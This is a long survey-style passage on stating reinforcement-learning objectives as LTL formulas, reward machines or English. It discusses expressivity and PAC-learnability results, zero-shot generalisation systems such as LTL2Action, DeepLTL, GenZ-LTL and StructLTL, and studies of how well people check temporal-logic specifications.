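Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, and found that LTL and reward machines can each produce a ranking that the other cannot.

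A small change in a robot's behavior can reduce its probability of satisfying an LTL formula from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot walks beside a canal forever and has probability p of stepping into the water at each step. If p is 0, it satisfies G ¬water ("never in the water") with certainty. If p is positive, whether 0.001 or 0.5, the robot will step into the water sooner or later, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. This probability therefore doesn't distinguish a robot that rarely steps into the water from one that does so half the time.

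A reward machine with discounted rewards cannot reproduce this ranking, in which all the imperfect robots tie below the perfect one. A tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the score, so if all the imperfect robots had the same score, the perfect one would have it too. For example, if the machine gives −1 for the first step into the water and γ is 0.9, the careful robot with p = 0.001 scores about −0.01, while the perfect robot scores 0. Few designers are likely to want LTL's ranking here, since it places a robot that slips once in a thousand steps no higher than one that jumps straight in.

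Conversely, even an ordinary Markov reward can rank three policies as good, acceptable and bad. An LTL formula is either true or false on a run. In a deterministic environment, each deterministic policy produces one run, so the formula can sort these policies into only two grades.

Programs that score whole runs can express much more, but they also have a limit. Suppose a designer wants the robot to reach the door with a probability of at least 0.5 and doesn't care how far above 0.5 it gets. Subramani and colleagues show that no score for individual runs can express this. If successful runs score higher than failed ones, the average score keeps rising as success becomes more likely, so the robot still has a reason to go from 0.5 to 0.6. The designer would have to apply the threshold to the probability itself, which can't be determined from a single run.

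The most expressive formalisms in the comparison include arbitrary rankings of policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general, though they did not study this. They also considered only policies without memory, and many but not all of their results carry over to policies with memory.

### Why "eventually" and "always" have no guarantee

An agent learns about its environment by trying things, so unlucky samples may mislead it. A realistic guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. A task is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can achieve this with a number of samples that we can bound in advance. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent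 doesn't know them.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The formula "*key* is true now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F door is not, because a robot that hasn't reached the door after a million steps may still get there.

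In their counterexample, a robot stands in front of a gate with two levers and must pull one at each step. One lever opens the gate with probability p per pull, and the other floods the passage with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. Both outcomes are permanent, and the robot doesn't know which lever is which.

The task is F gate, "eventually the gate is open". A robot that keeps pulling the right lever will succeed with certainty, however small p is. One that keeps pulling the wrong lever will certainly fail. But until something happens, the robot has no evidence about which lever is which, and can only guess. In N pulls, the probability of seeing anything happen is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For the robot to pick the right lever with probability at least 1 − δ, Yang and colleagues' lower bound requires:

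N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability p that a pull has an effect | Minimum number of pulls |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

The states, actions, required accuracy and required confidence are the same in all three environments. Any bound based only on those quantities would therefore be the same for every row, but the true requirement grows without limit as p approaches 0. The formula G ¬flood, "the passage is never flooded", has the same problem because the robot has to find the same lever.

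This affects both readings of the key-and-door task. "Never in the water" contains an "always" and an "eventually". "Dry until the door" has no "always", but the robot still has to reach the door at some unspecified time.

A deadline fixes this, because events too rare to show up in a reasonable number of samples are then also too rare to affect the result much. Suppose the gate must open within 100 steps. If p is 0.000001, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the robot can choose either lever without losing more than ε. If p is 0.001, the right lever succeeds in 9.5% of attempts, so the choice matters, but the levers' effects are also common enough for the robot to discover them.

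The robot's task could therefore become "fetch the key and reach the door within 100 steps, and stay dry until then". This changes the task slightly, since a robot that arrives at step 101 now fails. The new task is also tedious to write in plain LTL, where "dry for 100 steps" takes 100 terms joined by "and". Designers can instead use a language with time limits, or LTLf with a fixed episode length.

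Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety specifications, which require the agent to remain within a set of safe conditions forever. This holds even though their definition of the guarantee lets the algorithm keep learning indefinitely, as long as we can bound how many of its policies are more than ε worse than the best. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers more formulas, but the lack of a guarantee matters most for safety specifications, because people most want a guarantee that an agent will never do certain things.

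These theorems concern the worst case over all environments, so an agent may well learn F door quickly on an ordinary floor. Yang and colleagues ran existing LTL algorithms on the lever problem and on a second environment. With enough samples, they found near-optimal policies with high probability, but the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell. Someone who stops training after a million steps can't tell from the theory whether that was enough.

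### Four ways around the theorem

**Discounting.** One response is to give later events less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after step 66 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the discount acts as a soft deadline. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalizes this idea. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a fixed number of steps after which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that tolerance. Every such objective is PAC-learnable. F door is not uniformly continuous, because two runs can be identical for any number of steps and still score 1 and 0.

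The condition covers reward machines with discounted rewards. It also covers GLTL, Littman and colleagues' variant of LTL, in which each operator has a small chance of expiring at every step. However, discounting changes which policy is best. Suppose the robot must now commit to one of two levers. The quick lever opens the gate at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams permanently. The slow lever opens the gate with probability 0.01 per pull and never jams. The robot earns 1 when the gate opens.

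| Measure | Quick lever | Slow lever |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the gate eventually opens | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For the task "eventually open the gate", the slow lever is better, but the quick one scores higher with a discount factor of 0.99. Raising the factor to 0.9999 fixes this case. But if the slow lever worked only once in 100,000 pulls, its score would fall to 0.09 and the robot would again choose wrongly. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with discounted rewards avoids this error for every possible set of transition probabilities. Several methods approximate the true LTL objective more closely as their discount factors approach 1. The approximate objective is learnable at any fixed setting, but the designer can't know whether the setting is high enough without knowing the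 environment.

**Computable scores.** The 2023 paper also shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute its score to any desired accuracy. Such a program must base each approximation on a finite part of the run, so computability implies continuity. The result covers checking programs such as the parcel counter above when it is applied to recordings of 100 steps, even though its count would have no limit on longer recordings.

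The bound may be enormous, however, because the proof treats every possible history as a separate state. On a floor of 16 squares with four moves, there are 64 combinations of square and move, which gives 64¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁸⁰, histories of 100 steps. A designer would do much better to give the agent a compact memory, such as the counter. The paper's definition only requires the bound to be finite, whereas the 2021 theorem's definition also requires it to grow no faster than a polynomial.

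The lever problem becomes manageable if the robot knows more about its environment, such as that p is at least 0.001. After 1,609 pulls, the probability that it has seen nothing is then below 0.2. If it has seen nothing, it guesses and is right half the time, so overall it picks the right lever at least 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that takes the smallest transition probability as an input, and another that takes the time the environment needs to settle into a steady pattern. An engineer may be able to supply such a number for a machine with known failure rates, but doing so for a robot in a stranger's house would be much harder. Another option is an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its policy is, given the samples it has seen. In the worst case, it can report that the policy may be as bad as possible.

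The designer can use the long-run average reward per step instead of discounting. For F gate, the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step once the gate is open, so the average approaches 1 however long the gate takes to open. The quick lever therefore scores 0.9 and the slow one scores 1, matching their chances of success. Alur and colleagues show that this translation works for all tasks of reaching something or staying safe.

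No single reward machine that uses only the propositions can capture G F door, "keep coming back to the door", in every environment. A robot that returns to the door every million steps satisfies the formula, but its average reward can be almost the same as that of a robot that never returns. This doesn't rule out a machine built for the states of one particular environment.

Even where the translation to average reward works, it doesn't restore the guarantee, since Yang and colleagues note that average-reward algorithms also lack guarantees unless they make extra assumptions about the environment. Discounting avoids this difficulty, but it changes the meaning of "eventually", which average reward preserves.

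### What can a sentence express?

A sentence can mention nearly anything. "Clean exactly one room", "make as many deliveries as pickups" and "always be able to get back" are easy to say. So is "tidy the kitchen the way my grandmother would", which nobody could write as a formula. By this standard, natural language is the most expressive of the three forms.

The theorems above, however, apply to objectives that assign a definite value to every run or policy, and a sentence doesn't do this until someone interprets it. "Go to the door" could mean F door, which has no PAC guarantee, or "go to the door within a minute or so", which does. Most people would probably assume a time limit, but they might not agree on it. We can't tell whether the sentence is PAC-learnable until we choose a reading.

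When a task is given as a sentence, whatever computes the reward determines how that sentence is interpreted in training. A reward model that scores one image at a time, such as AGILE's, has all the limits of a Markov reward, however rich the sentence is. A grader that evaluates the whole run can distinguish more, but its judgements still determine which policy scores best, not the dictionary meanings of the words.

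People can nonetheless convey quite intricate tasks in words. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues studied this in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (2021), using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. One participant saw the examples and described the rule in words, and another had to apply it to a new grid using only the description. Participants produced successful instructions for 88% of the puzzles.

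The instructions resembled programs in some ways, but they drew on a much wider range of concepts than a typical programming language for such puzzles. They also contained material that a computer could not simply execute, such as hints on how to view the grid or check the answer. This suggests that much of a sentence's expressiveness depends on the reader, who shares the writer's concepts and can repair an incomplete instruction. The study doesn't show that the instructions had exact meanings, because two readers could understand a rule differently and still produce the same answer for the one grid they were given.

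### Tasks that the sensors cannot support

A task can be stated clearly in all three forms and still be impossible to do reliably because the robot cannot perceive what the task depends on. Suppose two keys are on the floor, only one fits the door, and they look identical to the robot's camera. The task can be written as the sentence "Fetch the key that fits", as the formula F fitting_key, or, in a simulator, as a program that checks the key's serial number. But if the robot may bring only one key and each is equally likely to fit, no policy can succeed more than half of the time.

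A weak sensor helps a little. Suppose the robot can weigh one of the keys, and the scale reads "heavy" 60% of the time for the right key and 40% of the time for the wrong one. The robot's best policy is to keep the key if the scale reads "heavy" and take the other if it doesn't, which succeeds 60% of the time. In general, when two situations are equally likely and call for different actions, the highest possible success rate is (1 + d)/2, where d is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of readings (here, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). More training cannot raise this limit, but more readings can if their errors are independent, and so can a new action, such as trying a key in the lock before choosing.

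The effect on training depends on where the labels come from. If the simulator supplies them, the reward is correct, but the success rate stops rising at 50% or 60%, which a designer could easily mistake for slow learning. If the robot computes the labels from its camera, it may reward itself for fetching either key, and its records will then show no failures.

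## Which form helps a learner carry out tasks it was not trained on?

A new task may combine familiar parts in a new way, such as "door, then key" for a robot trained on "key, then door", or it may mention something that never came up in training, such as a ladder. Agents trained on formulas and automata have handled new combinations well, at least in simulations where software reliably detects the relevant events. Language works better for tasks that mention unfamiliar things, because a language model has already learned something about them from text.

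### Why explicit parts help

One benefit of formulas is that training data is easy to generate. Vaezipoor and colleagues point out that training an agent on natural language takes a large set of instructions with matching reward functions, which somebody has to build by hand for each environment. With LTL, a short program can generate random formulas, and progression then computes the rewards. In LetterWorld, their seven-by-seven grid with twelve different letters, there are 12⁵ = 248,832 tasks of the form "visit these five letters in this order". Their full generator also allows several sequences to run in parallel, which gives more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks. Almost every formula in a test is therefore new to the agent.

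Formulas also break down into parts that recur. Suppose a floor has zones in four colours that never overlap, and each step of a task is to reach one colour while avoiding some, all or none of the others. Each of the four colours can be paired with 2³ = 8 sets of colours to avoid, which gives 32 possible steps. An agent that has mastered all 32 can, in principle, carry out a sequence of any length. The interpreter in Program Guided Agent exploited the same property of programs. But the number of possible steps grows quickly, reaching 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 with ten colours. The steps can also interfere with one another, as in the locked-room example, where the choice of blue square determined whether the agent could reach the red one.

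Researchers have therefore disagreed about how much of the formula the policy should see.

### Reading the whole formula

LTL2Action, a 2021 system by Vaezipoor and colleagues, gives the policy the whole remaining formula, encoded as a vector. To compute the vector, the system first represents the formula as a tree. For F(key ∧ F door), the outer F is the root, ∧ is below it, and *key* and F door are below ∧. A graph neural network then updates the vector at each node using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Information moves only up the tree, so the network processes F door in the same way wherever it appears in a longer formula. The policy receives the vector at the root.

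The network can learn what the operators mean before the agent enters any environment. In a pretraining game, the agent receives a formula and chooses one proposition to make true at each step, aiming to make the whole formula true as quickly as possible. The game runs fast because the agent doesn't have to move through a space. The pretrained network then learned faster in LetterWorld.

Vaezipoor and colleagues also tested formulas larger than any in training. The table gives average total rewards on tasks with letters to avoid, where success earns 1 and a violation earns −1. The longer sequences have up to six steps, compared with three in training, and the last column has up to three parallel sequences, compared with two. A GRU is a standard network that reads the formula symbol by symbol.

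| Agent | Training sizes | Longer sequences | More parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree network, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| GRU, formula never updated | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Sees only which letters would help or harm next | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

The first two agents received the same formulas and the same updates after each step, but only one handled longer sequences. A formal specification therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation, which also depends on whether the network uses the formula's structure. Updating the formula, known as progression, mattered even more. Without it, the agent had to track its own progress and did badly even on tasks of the sizes it was trained on.

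The last row shows a "myopic" agent, which considers only the next step. It did not generalise better in the experiments by Vaezipoor and colleagues, although they had thought it reasonable to expect this because such an agent has less to learn.

### From formulas to lists of subgoals

Later systems first convert the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. This lets them handle tasks like G F door ("keep coming back to the door"), for which LTL2Action's reward is always 0. Software searches the automaton for paths that lead to a loop through an accepting state. Each path gives a list of subgoals, each with something to reach and something to avoid. For "dry until the door", the list is "reach the key, avoid water" and then "reach the door, avoid water".

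DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy the whole list, which lets it plan ahead. The policy does not need to learn what "until" means, because the search has already dealt with the temporal operators. Training starts with easy lists and moves on to harder ones, up to a certain length.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, returned to the myopic approach. Their system, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal. In training, the software draws a random subgoal, gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches it, and then draws another. The episode ends if the agent touches anything it should avoid. Because the policy never receives the whole sequence, its input is no more novel in a sequence of twelve subgoals than in a sequence of two.

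GenZ-LTL also simplifies what the agent perceives. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives among coloured zones and has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. Once the subgoal is fixed, the colours no longer matter, only whether a zone is one to reach or one to avoid. The software therefore passes on the readings for the target colour and merges the rest of the relevant ones by taking the shortest distance in each direction. Suppose the robot must reach blue and avoid yellow and magenta:

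| Readings | Ahead | Right | Behind | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Magenta | 3 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| **Merged "avoid" readings** | **3** | **2** | **9** | **4** |

The policy receives the blue readings and the last row. If the next subgoal is "reach green, avoid blue", it receives two sets of readings in the same format. All 32 subgoals become one task, "go to the good zone and stay out of the bad ones", so much of the generalisation happens before the learner is involved. The method requires that the readings for different propositions have the same format, up to a known transformation such as a rotation, and that there is a sensible way to merge them.

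The third change is that GenZ-LTL treats safety as a constraint. Most earlier systems instead subtract a penalty for a violation, which the agent can weigh against faster progress. In GenZ-LTL, a safety signal h is 1 if the agent enters a forbidden zone and −1 otherwise, and a second value function, V_h, estimates the highest value that h will reach. Training maximizes reward subject to V_h ≤ 0 wherever that constraint can be met. When the automaton offers a choice of subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected reward and λ is a learned weight that depends on the state.

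Finally, GenZ-LTL gives up on a subgoal that takes much longer than any subgoal took in training. Guo and colleagues tested this with the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), on floors where blue and green never overlap. The other agents tended to get stuck looking for a spot that was both blue and green, while GenZ-LTL eventually switched to magenta.

The table gives success rates on 16 formulas that the agents were not trained on. Guo and colleagues took the simpler ones from the DeepLTL paper and wrote the harder ones, which have longer sequences and more to avoid. RAD embeddings are vectors that a pretrained network computes from an automaton.

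| Method | LetterWorld, simpler | LetterWorld, harder | ZoneEnv, simpler | ZoneEnv, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| RAD embeddings | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

LTL2Action's scores look surprisingly low given the results in its own paper. In that paper, the larger test formulas came from the same generator as the training formulas, so their structure was familiar. These 16 formulas combine operators in other ways. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop for RAD embeddings to the same cause, since that network was pretrained on a fixed distribution of automata. An agent that reads the whole specification can therefore perform poorly when the structure is unfamiliar, even if it knows how to do every step.

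GenZ-LTL also broke rules less often on tasks that never end. In ZoneEnv, it entered a forbidden zone in 3% to 7% of runs, depending on the formula, while DeepLTL did so in 13% to 39%. These runs were ten times as long as the training episodes.

### When the next step is not enough

In these tests, reaching one zone never made another unreachable. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) added a rule that all the green zones disappear when the agent first enters a purple zone. If the task is "blue, then green", the shortest way to blue may cross purple, and the first subgoal does not include avoiding it.

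Their system, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole list of subgoals, as DeepLTL does, but describes each one differently. DeepLTL lists every set of true propositions that would complete the subgoal. Suppose the propositions are *door*, *key*, *lamp* and *water*, any of which can be true together, and the subgoal is to be at the door on dry ground. The list is then {door}, {door, key}, {door, lamp} and {door, key, lamp}. StructLTL uses a standard algorithm from circuit design to find the shortest equivalent formula, which is door ∧ ¬water.

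A small network then builds a vector for the formula from its parts. Each proposition has its own learned vector, and a learned transformation turns the vector for *water* into one for ¬water. The network adds up the vectors for parts joined by "and" and transforms the sum, then does the same for the alternatives joined by "or". It can therefore compute a vector for a combination that did not appear in training, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the parts. An attention mechanism adjusts the vector for the current subgoal based on later subgoals in the list, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

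Jackermeier and colleagues tested the agents in ZoneEnv with the purple rule and in a simulated warehouse, where an agent carries crates and vases between regions. The table shows the agents' success rates, averaged over each group of tasks.

| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five zone tasks that need little foresight | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Three zone tasks that need foresight | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
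| Ten warehouse tasks | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.75* | 0.93 |

The asterisk marks a version of GenZ-LTL without merged readings. Merging doesn't apply in the warehouse, where some propositions concern what the agent is carrying and several can be true at once. On one task, taking a crate to region B without putting it down on the way, this version succeeded 6% of the time and StructLTL 95%.

GenZ-LTL did much worse than both DeepLTL and StructLTL when an early step could spoil a later one, but it was still the fastest on the zone tasks when it succeeded. An engineer might reasonably prefer it where actions have few lasting side effects. A kitchen is probably more like the floor with the purple zones, because some actions there, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone.

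The warehouse experiments also tested compositional generalisation. The agents trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", and the test tasks joined three, such as being in a certain region while carrying both a crate and a vase. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of attempts, depending on the task. DeepLTL succeeded in 70% to 78% on three of the six tasks but only 4% to 12% on the others, probably because it cannot interpret an unfamiliar set of labels from the individual labels in it. Both systems received equally formal specifications, so the benefit again came from giving the network access to the parts of each condition.

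StructLTL trained on lists of at most two subgoals, but it also did better than the other systems on nested tasks with up to twelve. Its success rate fell as the tasks got longer. Some decline is inevitable, because an agent that completes each step 98% of the time will complete twelve in a row only 78% of the time (0.98¹²).

### Do the results hold in other environments?

Most of this evidence comes from LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, which the LTL2Action paper introduced. Even within ZoneEnv, Guo and colleagues found that every method performed worse when they enlarged the zones or added more, though GenZ-LTL still performed best.

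Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecRLBench* that tests in one environment, or a few similar ones, give little idea of how well these methods generalise. Their benchmark has 19 environment variants. The robot may be a simple point, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker, and it may perceive the coloured zones through distance readings or a camera. In some variants the zones move, so zones of different colours may overlap temporarily. Others have several robots that must reach certain zones at the same time, or a robot arm with separate rules for the arm and the gripper. For example, the gripper might have to reach a green zone while the rest of the arm stays out of blue zones.

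The benchmark compares five methods, including LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and RAD embeddings, but not StructLTL. It reports that new difficulties emerge as formulas and environments become more complex, so the near-perfect scores in ZoneEnv may not be typical of formal specifications in general. GenZ-LTL and the benchmark come from largely the same team, so an independent comparison would be useful.

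Even the benchmark leaves out two of the harder parts of real work. The arm reaches for places but never grasps anything, and the software computes the labels from the simulator's true state, as in all the experiments above. A robot that mistakes a puddle for a shadow would progress its formula incorrectly, and none of these results show how well learners would generalise with such errors.

### Automata against English

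The comparisons so far have been between formal methods. In *Learning Task-Conditioned Policies with Natural Language and Graph Embeddings of Formal Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2025) compared automata with English by giving agents the same tasks in both forms.

They first needed English sentences that meant exactly the same as the automata, and they produced them with a loop:

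1. A language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives an automaton and writes an instruction.
2. The model is given only the instruction and writes an automaton for it.
3. Ordinary software compares the two automata. If they accept the same sequences of events, the loop ends and the instruction is kept.
4. Otherwise, the software finds a sequence that one automaton accepts and the other rejects. The model receives this counterexample, along with all the earlier attempts, and writes a new instruction.

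Suppose the task is to reach the door without touching water first, and the model writes "Go to the door." The second automaton will accept the sequence "water, door", which the original rejects. Given this counterexample, the model might write "Go to the door while avoiding water", which should pass. The loop may never finish, and it rarely did well on larger automata. If an instruction passes, this model can translate it back correctly, which is good evidence that the instruction is clear, though some people might still read it differently.

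The loop produced 479 tasks that required reaching some tokens while avoiding others, 139 that required only reaching tokens, and 102 made by randomly altering tasks of these two kinds. A typical instruction was "go to token 1 or 9 while avoiding 2 and 8".

One group of agents received RAD embeddings of the automata. The network that computes these embeddings treats each state of an automaton as a node and each transition as an edge. It is trained using a game in which a player chooses events one at a time and two automata read them. The player scores by making the automata end differently, for example by completing one task and failing the other. If both automata describe the same task, the player cannot score. The network learns to make the distance between the two embeddings match the best possible score, so that two automata get the same embedding exactly when they describe the same task.

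The second group received sentence vectors from Qwen3 Embedding, a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, and a third group received both vectors. Everything else was the same. The agents trained for a million steps on either 100 or 400 of the reach-and-avoid tasks, in a small grid with numbered tokens. The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Training tasks | Agent receives | Trained tasks | New reach-and-avoid tasks | New reach-only tasks | Altered tasks |
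|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Automaton | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 400 | Sentence | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 400 | Both | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 100 | Automaton | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | Sentence | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 100 | Both | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In the main comparison, after training on 400 tasks, the sentence agent scored 0.60 on new tasks of the trained class, against 0.97 for the other agent. But the sentence agent succeeded on only 72% of its training tasks, so much of this gap reflects slow learning. The runs with 100 training tasks are better evidence about generalisation, because the sentence agent succeeded on 96% of those tasks but only 55% of new ones.

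The sentence agent did better on all three sets of new tasks when trained on 400 tasks than on 100, even though it had learned its training tasks less well. More varied instructions and longer training might therefore narrow the gap further, but the experiment doesn't show where the improvement would stop.

The sentence vectors may be part of the explanation. "Go to token 2 while avoiding token 3" and "go to token 3 while avoiding token 2" use the same words to describe opposite tasks. A general-purpose language model may well give them similar vectors, since both are about tokens and avoidance. Yalcinkaya and colleagues measured the distances between tasks and found sharper contrasts among the RAD embeddings.

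The experiment supports only limited conclusions about the two forms. The automata had at most four states, and most tasks took a single step, because the loop had trouble producing sentences for anything larger. The study also used only one sentence encoder, Qwen3 Embedding, which was trained on general text, whereas the RAD embeddings came from a network pretrained on automata of just this sort. A sentence encoder trained to separate these particular instructions might have done much better, so the experiment partly compares specialized training with general training.

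In another respect, the setup helped the sentence agent. After every step, software updated the automaton and looked up the sentence describing what remained. An agent told to visit token 2 and then token 4 would, on reaching token 2, receive the instruction "go to token 4". With only the original sentence, there would be no automaton to update, and the agent would have to track its own progress. LTL2Action's results without progression suggest that the agent would then perform much worse.

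Adding the sentence to the automaton neither helped nor hurt, as one would expect, since each sentence contained the same information as its automaton. Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that sentences could help in environments the agent can't fully observe, where "the key is usually in the kitchen" would be useful to know and hard to put into an automaton. They leave this to future work.

### Where language has the advantage

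The formula-based agents above generalise only within a fixed vocabulary. LTL2Action gives each proposition an arbitrary code, so *ladder* would have no connection to *stairs* or *climb* in its network. The agent would have to learn about *ladder* from scratch, even if it already handled "until" well.

A pretrained language model can connect the new word to ones the agent knows. Rocamonde and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to teach a simulated robot to kneel from a caption alone. But an agent may not use this knowledge, as shown by the robot models that succeeded even when told to "do something".

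Formal methods can gain some of this advantage. In preliminary experiments, Vaezipoor and colleagues replaced the arbitrary codes with descriptive features, and their agent could then handle some propositions it had not been trained on. An agent trained on *red ball* and *blue box*, for example, has already seen the features for *red box*. One could also use a language model's vector for each proposition's name, which would combine the structure of the formula with meanings learned from text. To follow a formula that mentions a ladder, the agent would also need a labelling function that recognises ladders, which the formula doesn't provide.

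How useful either form is may also depend on how abstract its descriptions are. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*, trained agents on a range of tasks so that they would learn new ones quickly. During training, the agents also had to predict representations of either English descriptions of the tasks or programs that generate the tasks. The researchers then compared the agents' inductive biases (the kinds of pattern they tend to pick up easily) with people's.

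Descriptions written by people made the agents more human-like than computer-generated sentences did. Programs had a similar effect when the software that wrote them could define new reusable commands, and a weaker effect when it could not. In both cases, the more effective descriptions used abstract concepts to convey more in less space. An agent with human-like biases should more easily learn the tasks that people tend to set, but it won't necessarily succeed at more new tasks.

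## Which form can people read, write and check correctly?

Researchers who work with temporal logic often call their specifications interpretable. The claim has some basis, since every symbol in a formula has a fixed meaning and formulas are usually short, whereas a neural network may have millions of weights with no obvious meaning. But "interpretable" can refer to the ability to read a formula, to write one or to check one, and a person may have one of these abilities without the others.

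A person who can read the earlier formula, F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬water, can put it into words as "reach the key, then the door, and never touch water". Predicting the behaviour it permits is harder, because the reader must realise that the robot may also visit the door before it has the key. Noticing what the formula omits is a separate task. If the carpet is new and the robot's wheels are dirty, the reader has to think of protecting the carpet, because the formula doesn't mention it.

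Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on interpretable or explainable temporal logic and found 25 that claimed people could interpret the specifications. Three of these cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none used it in their methods. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

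Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer of students learning Z, another formal specification language. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about recognising symbols, 79% of those about logical implications, and 63% of those about incomplete operations. They were taking a specification course, so the general public would probably do worse.

### Does this formula guarantee success?

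Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults. Most were volunteers from the general public, and 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home, sometimes while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each grid came with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that constrained the plans the blue team could follow. Participants chose one of three answers: every permitted plan wins, at least one permitted plan loses, or no plan satisfies the specification.

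Each participant judged 30 cases. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "every plan wins" would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants usually accepted both the valid specifications and, wrongly, those that permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. For example, a hospital manager checking F(disinfected ∧ F ward) might picture the robot visiting the disinfection station and then the ward, and never think of the unsafe run "ward, station, ward".

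Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help identify mistakes in practice. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better on average, though their scores varied widely. They were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Unfamiliar symbols don't fully explain the low scores. Siu and colleagues showed specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Participants preferred the text, so asking people which format they find clearest may be a poor way to choose one. Longer and more deeply nested specifications didn't produce significantly more errors either, but all the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

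The experiment is a limited guide to engineering practice because the game was new to every participant and a wrong answer cost them less than a dollar. An engineer who knows the robot might do better. The study also did not compare formulas with other kinds of policy description, so a formula could still be much easier to understand than a neural network.

### Can training help?

One remedy is to have people work through examples before they answer. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried this with 55 adults and a similar game. The agent had to reach a target in at most 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent, so a specification that allowed it to arrive at step 40 would be invalid.

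Two groups had to support their answers with examples. Before accepting a specification, they had to draw three winning routes that satisfied it, and before rejecting one, a losing route that satisfied it. For one of these groups, software checked whether each route satisfied the specification. A control group answered without having to give examples.

| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Control | 62% |
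| Drew routes | 66% |
| Drew routes, with feedback from software | 67% |

These differences were not statistically significant. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they had only two answers to choose from, so their scores can't be compared directly with the 45% in the earlier experiment. The comparison between the groups is weak evidence that the exercise doesn't help, because each group had only about 15 people after exclusions. Participants in the feedback group could also give up after three failed attempts at drawing a route, which counted as a wrong answer even if their final guess was right.

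The exercise may also have addressed the wrong difficulty. People can draw three winning routes while still looking only for confirmation, and someone who never thinks of a losing route has no reason to reject the specification. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in finding ways to break rules, as auditors do, may be more useful than practice in writing them. They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them.

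### Common mistakes with "until" and "eventually"

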